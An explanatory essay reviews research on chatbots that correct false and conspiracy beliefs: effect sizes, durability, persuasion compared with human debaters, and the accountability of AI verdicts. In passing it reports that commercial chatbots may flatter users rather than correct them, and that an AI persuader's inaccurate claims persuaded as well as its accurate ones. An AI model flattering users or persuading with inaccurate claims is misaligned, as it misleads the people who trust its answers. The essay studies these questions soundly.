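# Can AI correct false beliefs without becoming an unaccountable arbiter of truth?

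## What would make an AI that corrects people an arbiter of truth?

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text and writes answers to what people type. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok are LLMs that companies have set up for conversation. People now ask chatbots questions they used to take to a search engine, a newspaper or a well-informed friend, including whether a claim is true. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people in its global survey use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and a third of these users ask chatbots to assess how reliable a news source is.

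A chatbot that answers such questions will sometimes tell people they are wrong. This is a correction, a message meant to move someone from a false belief towards a true one, or from doubting a true claim to accepting it.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that apricot seeds cure cancer. The chatbot replies that the seeds contain amygdalin, which the body turns into cyanide, and that a drug made from amygdalin showed no benefit when doctors tested it on patients. He answers that his aunt ate the seeds and recovered. The chatbot asks whether she had any other treatment, and he remembers that she had surgery. On a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), his belief falls from 80 to about 50, and he decides not to buy the seeds for now.

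The man is now closer to the truth on a matter where a mistake could kill him, but he took the chatbot's word for it instead of looking up the trial. That makes the chatbot an epistemic authority for him, a source whose word people accept as a reason to believe something without checking it themselves. Everyone relies on such sources, from doctors to train timetables. But a doctor talks to a few dozen patients a day, while a handful of chatbots can have the apricot conversation with millions of people. If most of those people come away with the same verdict, the chatbot has become an arbiter of truth, a source whose verdicts settle in practice what many people treat as true. It can be one even when it is wrong. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) found that Americans' trust in headlines shifted after a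 chatbot's fact-check even when the chatbot was mistaken.

### Measuring a change of mind

The man's drop from 80 to 50 proves little by itself, because people's answers to the same question vary somewhat from day to day. If researchers recruit people who rated a false claim highly, some of them will have answered on a day when their rating happened to be higher than usual. If the researchers ask again later, the average will fall even without a correction, an effect called regression to the mean.

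To account for this, researchers randomly assign some of the believers to a control group, whose members talk with the chatbot about something unrelated or rate the claim twice without a conversation. Suppose both groups start with an average rating of 80, and afterwards the corrected group averages 62 and the control group averages 76. The control group fell 4 points without being corrected, so researchers attribute only 14 points of the corrected group's 18-point drop to the correction.

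Studies use different scales, so researchers usually divide the result by the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread around their average. If the standard deviation here is 28 points, the effect is 14 ÷ 28 = 0.5 standard deviations. Researchers write this as d = 0.5, or as g, which adjusts for small samples. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 leaves the average corrected person with a weaker belief than about 69% of the control group. An effect of 0.2 would make that 58%.

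An average change of 14 points could mean that everyone moved 14 points, or that a quarter of the people moved 56 points and the rest didn't change. People might also have become more suspicious of everything, which would lower their belief in false claims without making them better at telling true from false. Researchers call that ability discernment, and they can test it only if they also ask about true claims.

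### What corrections could do before chatbots

Long before anyone could have this sort of conversation with a machine, psychologists and political scientists studied corrections, mostly as short written messages, and found that they usually work, though modestly. Walter and Murphy (2018) pooled 65 tests of corrections in a meta-analysis, *How to unring the bell*. The average effect was a correlation of 0.35, or roughly 0.75 standard deviations. The correlation was 0.48 for misinformation that researchers had made up, but only 0.14, or a little under 0.3 standard deviations, for false claims from the real world. Presumably people give up a story they read ten minutes ago more easily than a belief they have held for years.

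How well a correction works also depends on who makes it and how long it is. *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021) reports that in simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, fact-checks reduced false beliefs in all four countries, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. A short comment from another user does much less. In *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (2025), Altay, Andı and colleagues showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom real Facebook posts about COVID-19, some with a short comment that debunked them. The comments lowered belief in the false posts by between 0.01 and 0.16 points on an accuracy scale from 0 to 3, and only one of the six comparisons was statistically significant. The British participants had barely believed the false posts before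 seeing a correction, so there was little to correct. The comments did not reduce belief in the true posts.

Conspiracy beliefs are hard to correct. Lukasz Stasielowicz's meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, combined 56 samples with 27,996 participants and found an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations. Interventions that checked specific claims and tailored their content to the belief could do better, with effects above 0.3. These figures are uncertain because Stasielowicz judged 82% of the studies to be at high risk of bias. Most studies also measured beliefs only immediately afterwards, as Dolan (2026) notes in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work best*. Still, a chatbot can check claims and tailor its content to each person. This is one reason a 2024 experiment in *Science* by Costello, Pennycook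 and Rand, in which an LLM argued with conspiracy believers, attracted so much attention.

A prominent paper, *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2023), seemed to point the other way, concluding that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. After Chan and Albarracín fixed some coding mistakes, the average effect was d = 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. *Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025) and *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) both traced this near-zero result to the arithmetic.

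Simmons imagines a study in which people read that eating ants cures COVID. Suppose the story raises their belief by 40 points and a correction then lowers it by 20. The study yields a correction effect of +20 and a persistence effect of −20, for the part of the false belief that remains. The meta-analysis averaged both kinds of effect, so these two would average to zero even though the correction reversed half of the increase in belief.

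Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, answered that debunking a claim means eliminating the belief, not just weakening it. They also pointed out that only 28% of the experiments reported both effects, and that researchers who study corrections may avoid publishing the ones that failed. They estimated the correction effect alone at 0.39 standard deviations. Their critics are right that the pooled average is weak evidence of whether corrections work, but the concern about unpublished failures is fair, so 0.39 may be too high.

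Misinformation can keep shaping people's reasoning even after a clear and credible correction. Researchers have studied this "continued influence effect" since the 1990s. In a classic experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. One report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. When asked about the fire afterwards, many people still blamed the paint and gas. It is not obvious how to get rid of this effect. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) told people whether the false report had been a lie or an honest mistake, and found no evidence that this helped.

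But the effect is small on average. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) found a correlation of 0.05 across 32 studies. The effect can also depend on the type of question researchers ask. In one closed-question experiment in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect*, people who had read misinformation and its correction did not differ significantly from people who had never read the misinformation.

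Later experiments cast doubt on the more alarming idea that corrections backfire, leaving people more convinced of the false claim than before. That idea owes much to a 2010 paper by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, in which conservatives who read a correction of the claim that weapons of mass destruction had been found in Iraq came to believe the claim more. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) reviewed later research. Nyhan and Reifler's second experiment did not reproduce the result among conservatives as a whole. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then corrected claims on 52 politically charged issues, with more than 10,000 participants, and found no backfire on any of them.

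Much of the apparent backfire may have been regression to the mean. In *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (2022), Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues had 920 people rate 21 false claims twice, three weeks apart. About half read corrections after the first rating, and no claim backfired more in that group than in the control group. The claims that seemed to backfire most were those that people rated inconsistently even without a correction. Stasielowicz did tell Dolan that some interventions seemed to strengthen conspiracy thinking, so backfire can't be ruled out, but it is rare enough that fear of it is a poor reason to leave a false claim uncorrected.

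### Four things an AI can do about a false claim

These experiments mostly concern a message and the person who reads it. Companies can give an LLM a larger part than that.

The most modest use of such an AI is to inform people on request. A woman pastes a headline into a chatbot and asks whether it is true. She chose the question, she knows she is asking a chatbot, and she can ask somewhere else.

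A chatbot can also rebut a claim unasked, as one did with the apricot seeds. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) reports that when a user states a belief that rests on a false claim, models often fact-check the claim without acknowledging the belief. This is unhelpful if the user is taking notes or looking for emotional support. An instruction can suppress the unwanted fact-checking, but the paper notes that someone could also use it to suppress legitimate corrections. Whoever writes a chatbot's instructions therefore has some control over how often it contradicts people.

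Labelling posts differs from answering questions because the verdict concerns one person's words and other people read it. The person who wrote the post may never have interacted with the LLM. Readers may see little more than "false", but a 2020 review by Swire-Thompson and colleagues describes an experiment in which a tag with no explanation substantially reduced belief. Labelling and answering sometimes overlap. On the social network X, people can ask Grok about a post in a public reply, so an answer to one user works as a label for everyone else who reads the thread.

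Platforms can go further and use an LLM's verdict to move a post down people's feeds or remove it. Altay and colleagues make a related distinction for human corrections, between comments that users happen to leave and systems that affect what a platform displays, and they think the systems may have more impact. Such systems are also harder to argue with. The man with the apricot seeds could at least bring up his aunt, but someone whose feed leaves out a post does not know there is anything to dispute.

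### Who answers for a mistake

Newspapers, courts and encyclopaedias also tell large numbers of people what is true, and they also get things wrong. The usual remedy is accountability, but people use the word for almost anything they like about an institution. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose them itself, but they have to be possible.

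Bovens's definition excludes transparency alone and prior public consultation, which are both often mistaken for accountability. Publishing information does not oblige anyone in particular to examine it. A company might usefully publish its chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that the chatbot receives before a user types anything. But the company is accountable for those instructions only if some body can make it explain them and can act if the explanation is bad. Consulting the public beforehand does not count, because an actor gives an account of what it has already done.

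In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 lawsuit in New York, lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The judge made them explain themselves and fined them $5,000. The lawyers answered for the error, but OpenAI, the company that made ChatGPT, did not. When someone at home believes a chatbot's false claim, there is no judge, and usually nobody else finds out.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) mentions the case as a warning about apparent authority and gives a more everyday example, in which a chatbot tells a user that, according to an agency's official notice, applications close on Friday. The wording suggests evidence but does not show any. A link to the notice would let the user check the claim. Contesting a verdict requires both a way to check it and a way to have it reconsidered. A user can object in the chat, and the chatbot may back down, but that usually changes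 nothing for the next person who asks.

An AI that corrects people becomes an unaccountable arbiter of truth when many people treat its verdicts as final, they cannot easily check or contest those verdicts, and nobody is held responsible for the errors. Each condition is a matter of degree. A national statistics office settles many questions, but it publishes its methods and answers to a parliament. Few people rely on a crank's blog, even though its author is accountable to nobody. A chatbot could meet all three conditions even if it were nearly always right, and philosophers of authority disagree about how worrying that would be.

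Most people do not yet rely on chatbots to decide what is true, at least in the news. The Reuters Institute found that only 1% of people call AI their main source of news. Across the 27 markets where it asked about checking, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4% said they always or often click through to the original source. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that only 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots find it easy to tell what is true and what is not.

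## Do conversations with an AI reduce false beliefs?

The best-known evidence that they can is Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in *Science* in September 2024. The three researchers suspected that many people who believe conspiracy theories had never heard a good answer to their own reasons. They doubted the common view that people hold these beliefs to satisfy a need for certainty, control or belonging, so that facts make little difference. Someone who has spent years reading that the moon landings were faked can often out-argue a sceptic who hasn't, and a general rebuttal may miss the evidence that convinced them. An LLM has information on nearly every such theory and can reply to whatever the person brings up.

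### The 2024 experiment

The researchers asked American volunteers to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence or events that had led them to believe it. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most capable models, condensed each answer into a single sentence. Participants rated how strongly they believed this sentence, the focal belief, from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded from the analysis anyone who rated it below 50 or whose answer was not really a conspiracy theory.

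About 60% of the participants then had a debunking dialogue, in which an AI uses evidence to argue against a false belief the person has described. The model's prompt included the participant's theory, reasons and rating, and an instruction to "very effectively persuade" the person in simple language. The participant's reasons served as the opening message, so the model's first reply could address them. The conversation had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

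The other 40% had an equally long conversation with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. This control group had also written down their theory and their reasons for it, so if spelling out a belief is enough to make people doubt it, their ratings should have fallen too.

In the first study, which covered 774 people in January 2024, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group. A second, larger study found a difference of 12.3 points, and a supplementary study with less attentive survey-takers found a difference of 11 points. In the first two studies, the debunking groups lost 21% and 19% of their initial belief, which is the source of the much-quoted 20% figure. Belief in the control groups hardly changed, falling by 1% and 3%.

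The two main effects were d = 1.15 and d = 0.79, measured in standard deviations. It is misleading to compare these with the average of 0.16 that Stasielowicz found for earlier attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs. Everyone in the analysis had started in the upper half of the scale, so their ratings were close together and the standard deviation was small, about 15 points in the first study. With a standard deviation of 28 points, the same fall would give d = 0.6. Some of the earlier studies also tested people who had never held the belief, so their ratings had little room to fall.

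Of the participants, 303 had named a theory that closely resembled one in a standard questionnaire, which they also filled in before and after the conversation. Their belief in the theory as the questionnaire worded it fell by 12 points more than the control group's. This suggests that participants weren't only backing away from the model's summary of their theory, which might have sounded cruder than what they had in mind.

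The effect varied less by subject than by how much the theory mattered to people. It was 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election and 11.8 points for theories about COVID-19, but only 5.8 points among people who gave their theory the highest rating for importance to their view of the world.

People also became a little more doubtful of conspiracy theories they had not discussed. Average belief in the 15 popular theories on the questionnaire fell by 3 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. For theories that a participant had believed at the start, belief fell by 9.4 points in the debunking group and 3.3 points in the control group. The control group's fall is probably regression to the mean, so the chatbot's effect was about 6 points.

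In the second study, people who had a debunking dialogue said they were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with other believers. They were not significantly less willing to join a protest in support of the theory, though few had wanted to in the first place.

To check whether the chatbot had persuaded people with made-up claims, Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker, who examined all 128 claims in a sample of conversations covering the 11 main kinds of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 of them (99.2%) true, one (0.8%) misleading and none false, and found no political bias. This is a good result, but the sample is small. If 1% of the chatbot's claims were false, a sample of 128 would still contain no false ones about a quarter of the time.

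About 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. The model had the same instructions to argue against these theories, but participants' belief in them did not fall significantly. The group was so small that its true average change could be anywhere from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise. Its change still differed significantly from everyone else's, which is some evidence that the conversations helped people tell true theories from false ones and did not just make them doubt whatever they had named.

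### Errors in the data

In February 2026 the paper won a prize from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*. In June the journal attached an expression of concern to the paper, a notice that warns readers of a possible problem while the editors investigate. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the association's summary of the notice, says that the published analysis did not use the screening criteria described in the paper, and that a mistake in merging code added extra rows to the public dataset. As a result, some of the paper's exact figures were hard to reproduce. The researchers gave *Science* a corrected analysis and said that its results matched the original ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The journal was still evaluating the corrected analysis when it published the notice.

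On 29 September 2026 the researchers added corrected data to the study's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The corrected samples contain 748 and 1,346 people. Across both samples, 2,044 people rated their belief before and after the conversation. In the revised summary, the fall in belief is still about 20%. Replacement supplementary materials are also mentioned in the archive, so a formal correction to the article was probably in preparation.

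The effect sizes given here for the 2024 experiment are the original ones. Some may change slightly, but a large change is unlikely. The original sample of 2,190 believers was only about 5% larger than the corrected samples, and removing so few people could hardly eliminate a gap of 12 or 17 points.

Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the result in two experiments at Dartmouth College, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Nyhan, whose 2010 paper made the backfire effect famous, was not one of the original researchers, which makes his experiments more reassuring than a reanalysis by the people who made the mistakes. But he gave Retraction Watch no effect sizes, so his experiments are better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

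### Antisemitism and election denial

Some false beliefs might be harder to shift because they are tied to a prejudice or a political loyalty. Costello, Pennycook and Rand have studied both kinds with other researchers.

*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports a January 2025 study of 1,224 American adults who thought at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories was more likely true than false. One of the six was that Jewish families such as the Rothschilds manipulate world events. About half of the people surveyed qualified. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, supported the study.

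Participants described their belief and their evidence, much as in the 2024 experiment. One group then discussed that belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, which had instructions to talk them out of it. A control group discussed the pros and cons of working from home. The third group also discussed working from home, then read a short warning that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous.

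The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated conversation and by 9.3 points more than the warning. The warning was a control for demand effects, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Anyone who read it could guess the purpose of the study, but it lowered belief by only about 4 points. Demand effects therefore probably explain little of the result, though several minutes of argument may put more pressure on a person than a single notice.

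The study also shows why a standard rebuttal struggles. Some participants believed in the "Great Replacement", a supposed plot to replace white Christians with other groups. Of the distinct claims they made to support it, 60% came from only one person each. A leaflet that answered the most common arguments would have missed most of these claims.

The chatbot reduced belief less among the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in the antisemitic theories overall. It did not make participants in general feel more favourable towards Jews, but among the 266 who had started with an unfavourable view, favourability rose by 7.3 points more than in the control group. This rise is weaker evidence that the chatbot corrects false beliefs than the fall in belief is, because a feeling about a group cannot be shown to be false.

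*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. The experiments took place before the 2024 election, when the subject was highly political. In each dialogue, the AI either tailored information to the participant's claim or fitted its arguments to the participant's values. Both approaches lowered belief compared with an unrelated conversation and with a plain statement that the claim was wrong. The two approaches did not differ significantly, so the appeal to values seems to have added little.

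The strongest election deniers changed their minds the most, but the most conspiratorial participants in the antisemitism study changed less. These findings may not conflict, because a person who rates a claim at 95 can drop further than one who rates it at 60, and very high ratings tend to fall even without an intervention. Rabb and colleagues looked instead at how many related theories a person believed and how strongly, which may be a better sign of commitment than confidence in a single claim.

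### Theories that are only days old

Historians, journalists and courts have had time to answer claims about the Rothschilds or the 2020 election, and an LLM can draw on those answers from its training data. Just after a shocking event, there is much less to draw on, yet this is when new conspiracy theories spread. Within a week of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, half of Americans had heard the claim that the shooting was staged, and 11% believed it.

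Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran one experiment within 11 days of that shooting and another about a week after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They analysed data from 472 people in the first and 1,042 in the second, all with conspiratorial views of the event. Half of the participants had at least five rounds of conversation with a version of Google's Gemini model instructed to argue against their theory. A quarter debated cats versus dogs with it. The remaining quarter read a list of 15 facts about the event, with citations to news organisations.

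The debunking dialogue lowered participants' belief in their own theory by 7.0 points more than the unrelated chat in the Trump study and 7.5 points more in the Kirk study, roughly half the effect in the earlier experiments. The lack of evidence may be one reason. Another is that these studies also included people whose views were only possibly conspiratorial. In the Trump study, this group rated the idea of a cover-up at 48.5 on average before the conversation, so many of them had little belief to lose.

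The chatbot relied less on facts when less was known about the attacker. With the man who shot at Trump, about whom almost nothing was known, it relied more on asking questions, recommending credible sources and advising people not to jump to conclusions. More was known about Kirk's killer, and its arguments were closer to those it uses against old theories. Following advice to wait for better evidence requires less trust in the chatbot than accepting its verdict on what happened.

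The risks are also greater in the first days. In 34 conversations the model wrongly said that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because its training data ended before his death. Seven of these conversations were with people in the main analysis, and excluding all 34 barely changed the immediate results. But someone who already suspects a cover-up could easily take the model's denial as part of it. Some early suspicions also turn out to be right. The researchers say one would hope debunking fails against a real conspiracy, at least where evidence of it is available. In the first week that evidence may not be available, and a model instructed to argue against every conspiracy theory will also argue against a true one.

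More people also dropped out of the debunking dialogue. In the Trump study, 32 people in that group left partway through, compared with 3 in the unrelated chat and none in the group that read the list. People who dislike being contradicted may be the first to leave, which would make the chatbot look more persuasive than it is, so the researchers counted everyone who left as unchanged. The chatbot still did better, but under the least favorable assumptions about who had left, the Trump study was too small to establish that it beat the list of facts.

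### Compared with ordinary text

A chat about cats and dogs is a weak comparison. A newspaper or health agency considering a chatbot needs to know whether it works better than the article or leaflet people would otherwise read. The table shows how much more belief fell with the debunking dialogue than in each comparison group, in points out of 100.

| False belief | Model | Compared with an unrelated chat | Compared with a short text |
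|---|---|---|---|
| Any conspiracy theory, first study | GPT-4 Turbo | 16.8 | not tested |
| Any conspiracy theory, second study | GPT-4 Turbo | 12.3 | not tested |
| Antisemitic theories | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.1 | 9.3 (warning) |
| Trump shooting | Gemini Pro 1.5 | 7.0 | 5.6 (list of facts) |
| Kirk assassination | Gemini Pro 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 (list of facts) |

The list of facts is a fairer comparison than the warning, which gave people no reasons. The list alone lowered belief in the participants' own theories by only about 1 point, so subtracting its effect from the chatbot's leaves almost all of the chatbot's effect.

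The chatbot's advantage over the list was smaller or absent on broader questions. It reduced general belief in a cover-up of the Trump shooting by 3.2 points more than the list did, a difference just short of statistical significance. In the Trump study, neither the chatbot nor the list raised trust in the official explanation much, perhaps because there was hardly an official explanation yet. In the Kirk study, the chatbot raised trust by 5.1 points compared with the unrelated chat, but by only 2.2 points compared with the list, which was not statistically significant.

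So the chatbot did best on the claim that participants had put into their own words, which it could answer directly. This suggests that a chatbot is most useful where people believe something for many different reasons, as with the Great Replacement. Where most people share the same few doubts, such as worries about a vaccine's side effects, a good leaflet may do nearly as well. An agency can also check every word of a leaflet before anyone reads it, which it cannot do for a million conversations.

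### Who took part and what they still believed

"It's not a miracle cure," Costello said of the debunking chatbot in Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024). In the first study of the 2024 experiment, 27% of the people who had a debunking dialogue ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The other 73% still thought their theory was at least as likely to be true as false. Among participants in the antisemitism study who talked with the debunking chatbot, the average belief rating fell from 82 to 67, and most still believed afterwards but with less confidence.

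The participants were also unusual believers, because they had signed up for paid online surveys and agreed to talk with an AI. Costello and colleagues doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to do so. They had not tested people active in conspiracy groups or anyone outside the United States. Rabb and colleagues add that some people might see a debunking chatbot as part of the conspiracy, and suggest being open about its purpose and instructions.

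All of the main results are people's ratings of their own beliefs, which are the natural way to measure a belief but don't show what people do next. The 2024 experiment also asked about intentions, but people can easily say in a survey that they intend to unfollow an account without doing it. In the Kirk study the dialogue had no effect on support for political violence, which was already low.

Finally, the chatbots in these experiments were told to change people's minds, while ordinary chatbots usually are not. In The Wall Street Journal's *How AI Talks People Out of Conspiracy Theories* (2026), Rand said that information from commercial chatbots seems to be "pretty good", but that they are also meant to give answers people like. He said it is unclear how much they will correct users and how much they will flatter them. He also warned that a chatbot might be told not to be entirely accurate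 or neutral. Rand expects debunking chatbots to arrive soon on X and Facebook, where both the person who posted the claim and others reading the comments would see the correction.

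## How long do the corrections last?

The debunking experiments measured belief within minutes of the conversation. A person who doubts a conspiracy theory at that point may believe it again within days, after returning to the friends or videos they learned it from. Researchers therefore contact participants again weeks or months later to measure durability, the share of the immediate change in belief that remains.

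### Follow-ups of the debunking experiments

In the first study of their 2024 experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to rate their belief in their conspiracy theory again after 10 days and after two months. Both times, ratings had changed by less than one point on average since the end of the conversation, with a margin of error of about two points. The conversation had lowered belief by 16.8 points, so nearly all of the effect seems to have lasted.

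The smaller effect on conspiracy theories that participants had believed but not discussed also lasted. The gap between the debunking group and the control group was about 6 points on the day of the conversation and 5.3 points after two months. These figures predate the correction of the data, but Costello and colleagues still report in the corrected archive that the effect remained after two months.

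The effect in the antisemitism study was less durable. Rabb and colleagues contacted their 1,224 participants again after about five weeks, and 896 answered. The researchers estimated that 49% of the effect on belief remained, based on how well each person's change in rating just after the experiment predicted their change five weeks later. The figure would be 100% if everyone had kept their full initial change, and 0% if the initial changes had disappeared.

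But people who had talked with the debunking chatbot regained little of their belief. Their average rating was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 just after it and 70.3 five weeks later, so four-fifths of the drop remained. The effect shrank mainly because the control group's ratings also fell during those five weeks, probably through regression to the mean. The figure of about half is therefore a better measure of the chatbot's lasting effect than four-fifths.

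This also makes the two studies look more alike. Costello and colleagues' figures show how far ratings moved after the conversation. On that measure, the ratings of debunked participants in the antisemitism study regained only about 3 of the 15 points they had lost.

### Who comes back

Some people never answer a follow-up survey, and this can make a correction seem to last longer than it does. Suppose 100 people talk with a debunking chatbot. Half of them lower their belief rating by 30 points and enjoy the conversation, while the other half don't change their minds and find it irritating. The average drop is 15 points. Two months later, 45 of the people who enjoyed it answer the survey, but only 25 of the irritated ones do. If no one's belief has changed since, the average drop among these 70 people is about 19 points. If a fifth of the effect has faded, the average is still about 15 points,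 so the survey shows no loss.

In the 2024 study, about 16% of participants were missing after 10 days and about 32% after two months. Costello and colleagues found that the people who returned had started with much the same beliefs as those who didn't. That is only slightly reassuring, because the people who returned could still have changed their minds more during the conversation. The dropout rates are more reassuring, at 32.1% in the debunking group and 31.1% in the control group. If the chatbot had put off the people it failed to persuade, the debunking group should have lost noticeably more people.

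The researchers also calculated the effect on the pessimistic assumption that everyone who did not return had fully reverted to their original belief, and got 12.7 points. That calculation used a missing share of 14%, which is closer to the share missing at 10 days than at two months. If everyone missing at two months had reverted and the rest had kept the full effect, the overall effect would still be about 11 points. Selective return could therefore hide a good deal of fading, but it is unlikely to account for the whole result.

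### Corrections without a debunking chatbot

Ordinary corrections can also last for a while, as most of the fact-checks tested in four countries did. In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*, Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues tested a more intensive correction about election fraud, the subject of the AI conversations in *Dialogues on Democracy*. In the last four days before the 2024 US presidential election, they gave 871 conservative Republicans a long course of prepared lessons. One group studied about 24 modules on how American elections work and on false claims of fraud from both parties. The control group studied the three branches of government. Participants earned small bonuses for correct quiz answers but not for changing their beliefs. Both groups could ask an AI tutor to explain the material, so the correction was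 not purely human, but no chatbot was set up to argue with them.

The lessons on elections raised general confidence in election integrity by 9.6 points on a 100-point scale, and confidence in the 2020 election by 10.9 points. Two weeks later the effects were 3.6 and 3.4 points, or 38% and 32% of their original size.

These are cautious estimates. Stagnaro and colleagues assumed that everyone who did not return had gone back to their original belief. Donald Trump also won the election between the two surveys, which probably made Republicans in the control group trust elections more and narrowed the gap between the groups. The participants and beliefs were too different to compare these results fairly with those from the debunking chatbots, but nothing in them suggests that corrections from an AI fade faster than others.

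### Political opinions after ten months

The longest follow-up concerns political opinions. A chatbot can change someone's opinion on a policy, but this is not a correction, because the opinion was not false.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people how far they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. The researchers did not say which it was. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

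The human persuaders included 56 debaters and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the ten positions themselves, and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers.

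The AI probably won because it could say so much so quickly. It averaged 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, the researchers surveyed the participants again, and 2,782 responded. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers estimated that 14% of the effect remained, but given the margin of error, the true share could be as low as 3% or as high as 26%. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

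Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the immediate and later effects from the same people's conversations, which avoids the problem in the example of the 100 people. However, they registered only the original experiments in advance, not the follow-up.

The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. There was reason to expect its effect to fade faster, because a rapid stream of claims leaves people little time to think of objections, and attitudes that people form without much thought tend not to last.

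### Do facts last longer than opinions?

| What changed | Method | Time since | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | AI conversation | 2 months | nearly all |
| Belief in an antisemitic theory | AI conversation | 5 weeks | about half |
| Beliefs about election integrity | Prepared lessons | 2 weeks | about a third |
| Opinion on British policy | AI conversation | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
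| Opinion on British policy | Human persuader | 5 to 10 months | 5% |

There are good reasons to think corrected factual beliefs might outlast changed opinions. A man who learns why the flag appears to wave in the moon landing footage has an answer ready the next time somebody mentions it. But his opinion on a tax depends on many considerations, and one conversation adds only a few. He will also keep hearing about taxes from politicians, newspapers and friends, who may remind him why he held his old opinion.

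Costello and colleagues also suggest that their results lasted because participants thought seriously about the evidence. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hackenburg and colleagues' AI also relied heavily on factual claims, and most of its effect still disappeared.

The evidence that effects on factual beliefs last longer than effects on opinions is weaker than the table suggests, because the follow-ups took place at different times. If an effect halved every five weeks, as it roughly did over the first five weeks of the antisemitism study, less than 1% would remain after ten months, far less than the 14% that did. Over similar periods, the gap between facts and opinions is small. *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, an earlier study of opinions, found that 36–42% of the effect remained after one month, compared with 49% after five weeks in the antisemitism study.

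The antisemitism study also measured how favourably participants viewed Jews. Among those who started with an unfavourable view, Rabb and colleagues estimated that 53% of the improvement remained, about the same as for belief in the conspiracy theories. However, when they compared the groups after five weeks, they found a significant difference in belief but not in favourability. The group with unfavourable views was small, so these results are inconclusive.

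A direct test would have one chatbot argue with similar people about a factual claim and a policy opinion, then measure their views on both after the same interval. None of these experiments did that. For now, the case that factual corrections last especially long depends mostly on the two-month result from 2024.

### Judging the next claim alone

Even a permanent correction deals with only one claim, so a person who meets a new false claim every day would benefit more from better discernment. The lasting fall in belief in other conspiracy theories is not good evidence that discernment has improved, because belief would also fall if people had become more suspicious of everything.

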